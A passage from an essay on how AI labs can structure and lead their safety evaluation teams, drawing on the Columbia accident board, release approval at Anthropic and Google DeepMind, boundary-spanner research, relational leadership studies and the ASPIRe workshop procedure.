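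The accident only partly supports the case for separate teams, though. The board also found that NASA kept its system safety engineers apart from mainstream engineering, where they had too little influence to affect the design. NASA's structure had the drawbacks of both arrangements, because safety staff were too far from the engineers and too dependent on the programme's managers.

The board recommended an independent technical engineering authority. It would be responsible for the technical requirements, and only it could grant exceptions. It would decide which events counted as anomalies and verify for itself that a shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

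In an AI lab, the equivalent would be a group of strong researchers that has its own computing power and must give permission before a launch manager can skip or shorten a test. Evaluators normally have to convince executives to delay a launch, but under this arrangement the launch manager would have to convince someone with no deadline to allow an exception.

The board reasoned backwards from a disaster and did not test its remedy. Columbia's last flight was the shuttle programme's 113th, and 111 of the earlier flights had returned safely, so a weak safety organisation can go a long time without a fatal accident. Shuttle requirements changed slowly, whereas a lab may have to rewrite its tests for every model. An independent authority might also strengthen the feeling of "us" and "them", but it seems worth some extra hostility when decisions could kill many people.

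### Who approves a release at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic has given one executive much of this authority. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company's rules for managing catastrophic risks, committed it to keeping a Responsible Scaling Officer. Under the version that took effect in October 2024, the officer and the chief executive together decided whether the test results and safeguards allowed a release. That month Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer.

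Colleagues will find it hard to ignore a co-founder, and Kaplan can understand the tests. But as chief science officer, he also helps lead the research the policy is supposed to restrain. The arrangement therefore provides the skill and authority the Columbia board wanted, but not the freedom from schedules.

In reviewing its first year under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic found that it had finished its most recent evaluations three days after a three-month deadline, and that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities. It then extended the interval between evaluations to six months, arguing that rushing makes them worse. That may well be right, but the company can extend these deadlines whenever it chooses because it sets them itself.

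Anthropic has since given people outside management more say. According to the policy's change log (Anthropic, 2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, can now request an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports and approve the reviewers. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* adds that the board and the Trust must approve any decision to go ahead that rests partly on marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds to what already exists elsewhere. The safety team does not hold these powers, so an evaluator still needs someone to tell the Trust that a review is worth having. A smaller change from early 2026 may help with this, since staff can now ask informally whether something breaches the policy, which is easier than accusing a colleague.

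Google DeepMind relies more on committees. According to Google (2026), its Launch Review forum approves model releases, and other reviews cover the many applications that use the models. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* describes a Responsibility and Safety Council, which judges projects against Google's AI principles and advises research and product teams. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, the vice president for responsibility, co-chair the council. An evaluator who can choose between the two should prefer a seat on the forum, because it can refuse a release and the council's role is to advise.

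The rules reviewers apply matter as much as who the reviewers are. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lets reviewers accept a model's remaining risk of misuse partly because other public models are just as capable and have few safeguards. An evaluator who is right about a danger can therefore be overruled because of a rival's weak safeguards. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the framework's new governance section thin and criticises its reliance on internal judgement.

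### Go-betweens

Approval rules settle who can stop a launch, but the teams still have to deal with each other between launches. Many organisations leave much of this contact to a few people in each group, whom researchers call boundary spanners. In 2006 Andreas Richter, Michael West, Rolf van Dick and Jeremy Dawson studied the boundary spanners of 53 work groups in five health-care organisations. They compared how strongly each boundary spanner identified with the group and with the organisation, how often they had contact with other groups, and how harmonious and productive relations between the groups were.

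Among boundary spanners who identified strongly with the organisation, those who also identified strongly with their own group tended to have better relations with other groups, which fits the idea of dual identity. This association was strongest among those who met the other groups often, although frequent contact on its own made less difference than the researchers had expected.

These results suggest that a manager who wants a peaceful launch would do better to send an evaluator who is devoted to both the safety team and the company than one who cares little about the team. Such a person is also more likely to pass on bad news, because the safety team's opinion matters to them.

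However, good relations could have produced the identification, rather than the reverse. Fifty-three groups is also a small sample for testing how three factors combine. And the researchers measured harmony and productivity, which a go-between can achieve by withholding awkward findings. To guard against that, a lab could send both teams every test report in full, so that the go-between explains the results but can't filter them.

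Go-betweens can also put their own jobs at risk. Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and OpenAI fired him over how he had communicated with METR. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak and two other dismissed researchers, Wang and Balesni, write that the company was still developing its policies during the investigation, and that close communication was essential to building trust. OpenAI maintains that its policies were clear. Whoever is right, a go-between shouldn't have to guess what counts as a secret. The three researchers asked the company to set out how staff may work with outside safety organisations.

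Anthropic has tried to do this in advance. The Hindustan Times article reports that the company gave METR staff access to its offices and internal systems similar to an employee's, and told its employees to share information with METR except in certain categories, such as the design of its models. OpenAI ran a pilot with researchers from METR and Redwood Research, though METR said the company had redacted some of the findings it could share. Outsiders like these can object without risking a promotion, but they depend on the company for access, so they are less independent than the Columbia board had in mind.

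### Leaders who describe a relationship

A leader of both teams has to explain how they fit together, and stressing only what they share can backfire, as it did in Hornsey and Hogg's experiments. In 2012 Michael Hogg, Daan van Knippenberg and David Rast proposed that leaders instead promote an "intergroup relational identity", in which each group's relationship with the other is part of what that group is. In a lab, the chief executive might describe evaluators as the people who try to break what the engineers build, and engineers as the people whose work is good enough to be worth testing that way.

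Evaluators who accept this can keep their separate identity, and objecting becomes part of their contribution to the company rather than disloyalty. Hogg and colleagues also advised leaders to work visibly with the other group themselves and to form a coalition with its leaders. Google DeepMind's council, which has two chairs, looks a little like such a coalition.

Rast, Hogg and van Knippenberg tested the central idea in three studies published in 2018. In the first two, with 170 and 121 participants, people whose group's distinctiveness was under threat preferred a leader who promoted a relational identity to one who promoted a single collective identity. People who faced no such threat preferred the collective message. In the third, with 136 participants, only the relational message improved threatened people's attitudes towards the other group. A safety team that has just lost its department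 would presumably count as a threatened group.

Most leaders come from one side or the other, and people tend to trust leaders from their own group more. Kershaw and colleagues reported experiments in 2021 in which relational language reduced this disadvantage for leaders from the other group. If that holds in companies, a vice president who rose through research could win over safety staff without having been one of them. However, these studies looked at opinions of leaders and of other groups. They didn't follow real teams through a year of decisions, and they can't show whether a team that likes its leader gets its way more often.

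Staff will also compare the message with the leader's other words and actions. According to Tech Brew, Altman has said that he doesn't feel in tune with much of traditional AI safety. In October 2026 he called the safety challenges of superintelligence immense and said he was grateful to Mądry for taking them on. Safety staff who remember the first remark may not believe the second until the company makes a sacrifice for safety, such as delaying a launch.

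### Building team identity before company identity

The ASPIRe procedure lets employees do some of this work themselves. Alexander Haslam and colleagues designed it in 2003 on the principle that people will accept a shared identity more readily if the organisation first recognises the groups they already care about. It has four steps:

1. Employees name the group of colleagues they feel closest to, which need not be an official team.
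2. Each of the main groups meets separately to agree on its goals and on what stands in their way.
3. The groups come together to find goals they share and ways of reconciling the rest.
4. They turn the results into a plan for the whole organisation.

The first step alone could be useful in a lab. Evaluators might name alignment researchers, the people working on the next launch, or everyone who joined before ChatGPT as their group. If so, executives who reorganise "the safety team" may be dealing with people who don't see themselves as one group, and may overlook the groups they do identify with.

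Peters, Haslam and colleagues (2012), in *Working With Subgroup Identities to Build Organizational Identification*, tried out the whole procedure on senior officers of a British military health service with about 1,800 staff. Twenty officers, including the director, came to a two-day workshop, and 16 completed every part. They devoted the first day to their own groups and the second to the organisation. After each day, they rated how far the activities had changed their views, from −3 (much less than before) to +3 (much more):

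| | Change after day one | Change after day two |
|---|---|---|
| Identification with own group | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| Identification with the organisation | 0.28 | 0.78 |
| Belief that the groups' goals fit together | 0.19 | 0.88 |
| Support for the organisation's strategy | −0.13 | 0.94 |

On the first day only the change in group identification was clearly above zero, but on the second day all four changes were. Working on shared goals did not weaken the officers' attachment to their own groups, as it might have if the two identities conflicted. This is encouraging for anyone who wants a safety team to be both close-knit and loyal to the company.

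The evidence is still thin. With 16 people, the true average for the second day's change in organisational identification could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 1.25. Peters and colleagues had no comparison group, so two days in a room with senior colleagues might have had the same effect without the four steps. The participants also had to report how much they had changed while at a workshop that two of the researchers had designed and the director was attending. The officers were already attached to the organisation, scoring 6.25 out of 7. They worked for different parts of a health service, so none of them had the job of stopping another's work.

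That last difference matters most for a safety team. The third step rewards agreement, and product managers may list long testing periods among the obstacles to their goals. A safety team could easily come out of the meeting feeling respected and committed to the company's plan, but with a week less for testing. To prevent this, a lab could have the safety team write down in the second step which test results would make it oppose a launch, and keep those limits out of the bargaining in the third. The teams could still negotiate almost everything else, including who pays for the tests and how early evaluators see the model.
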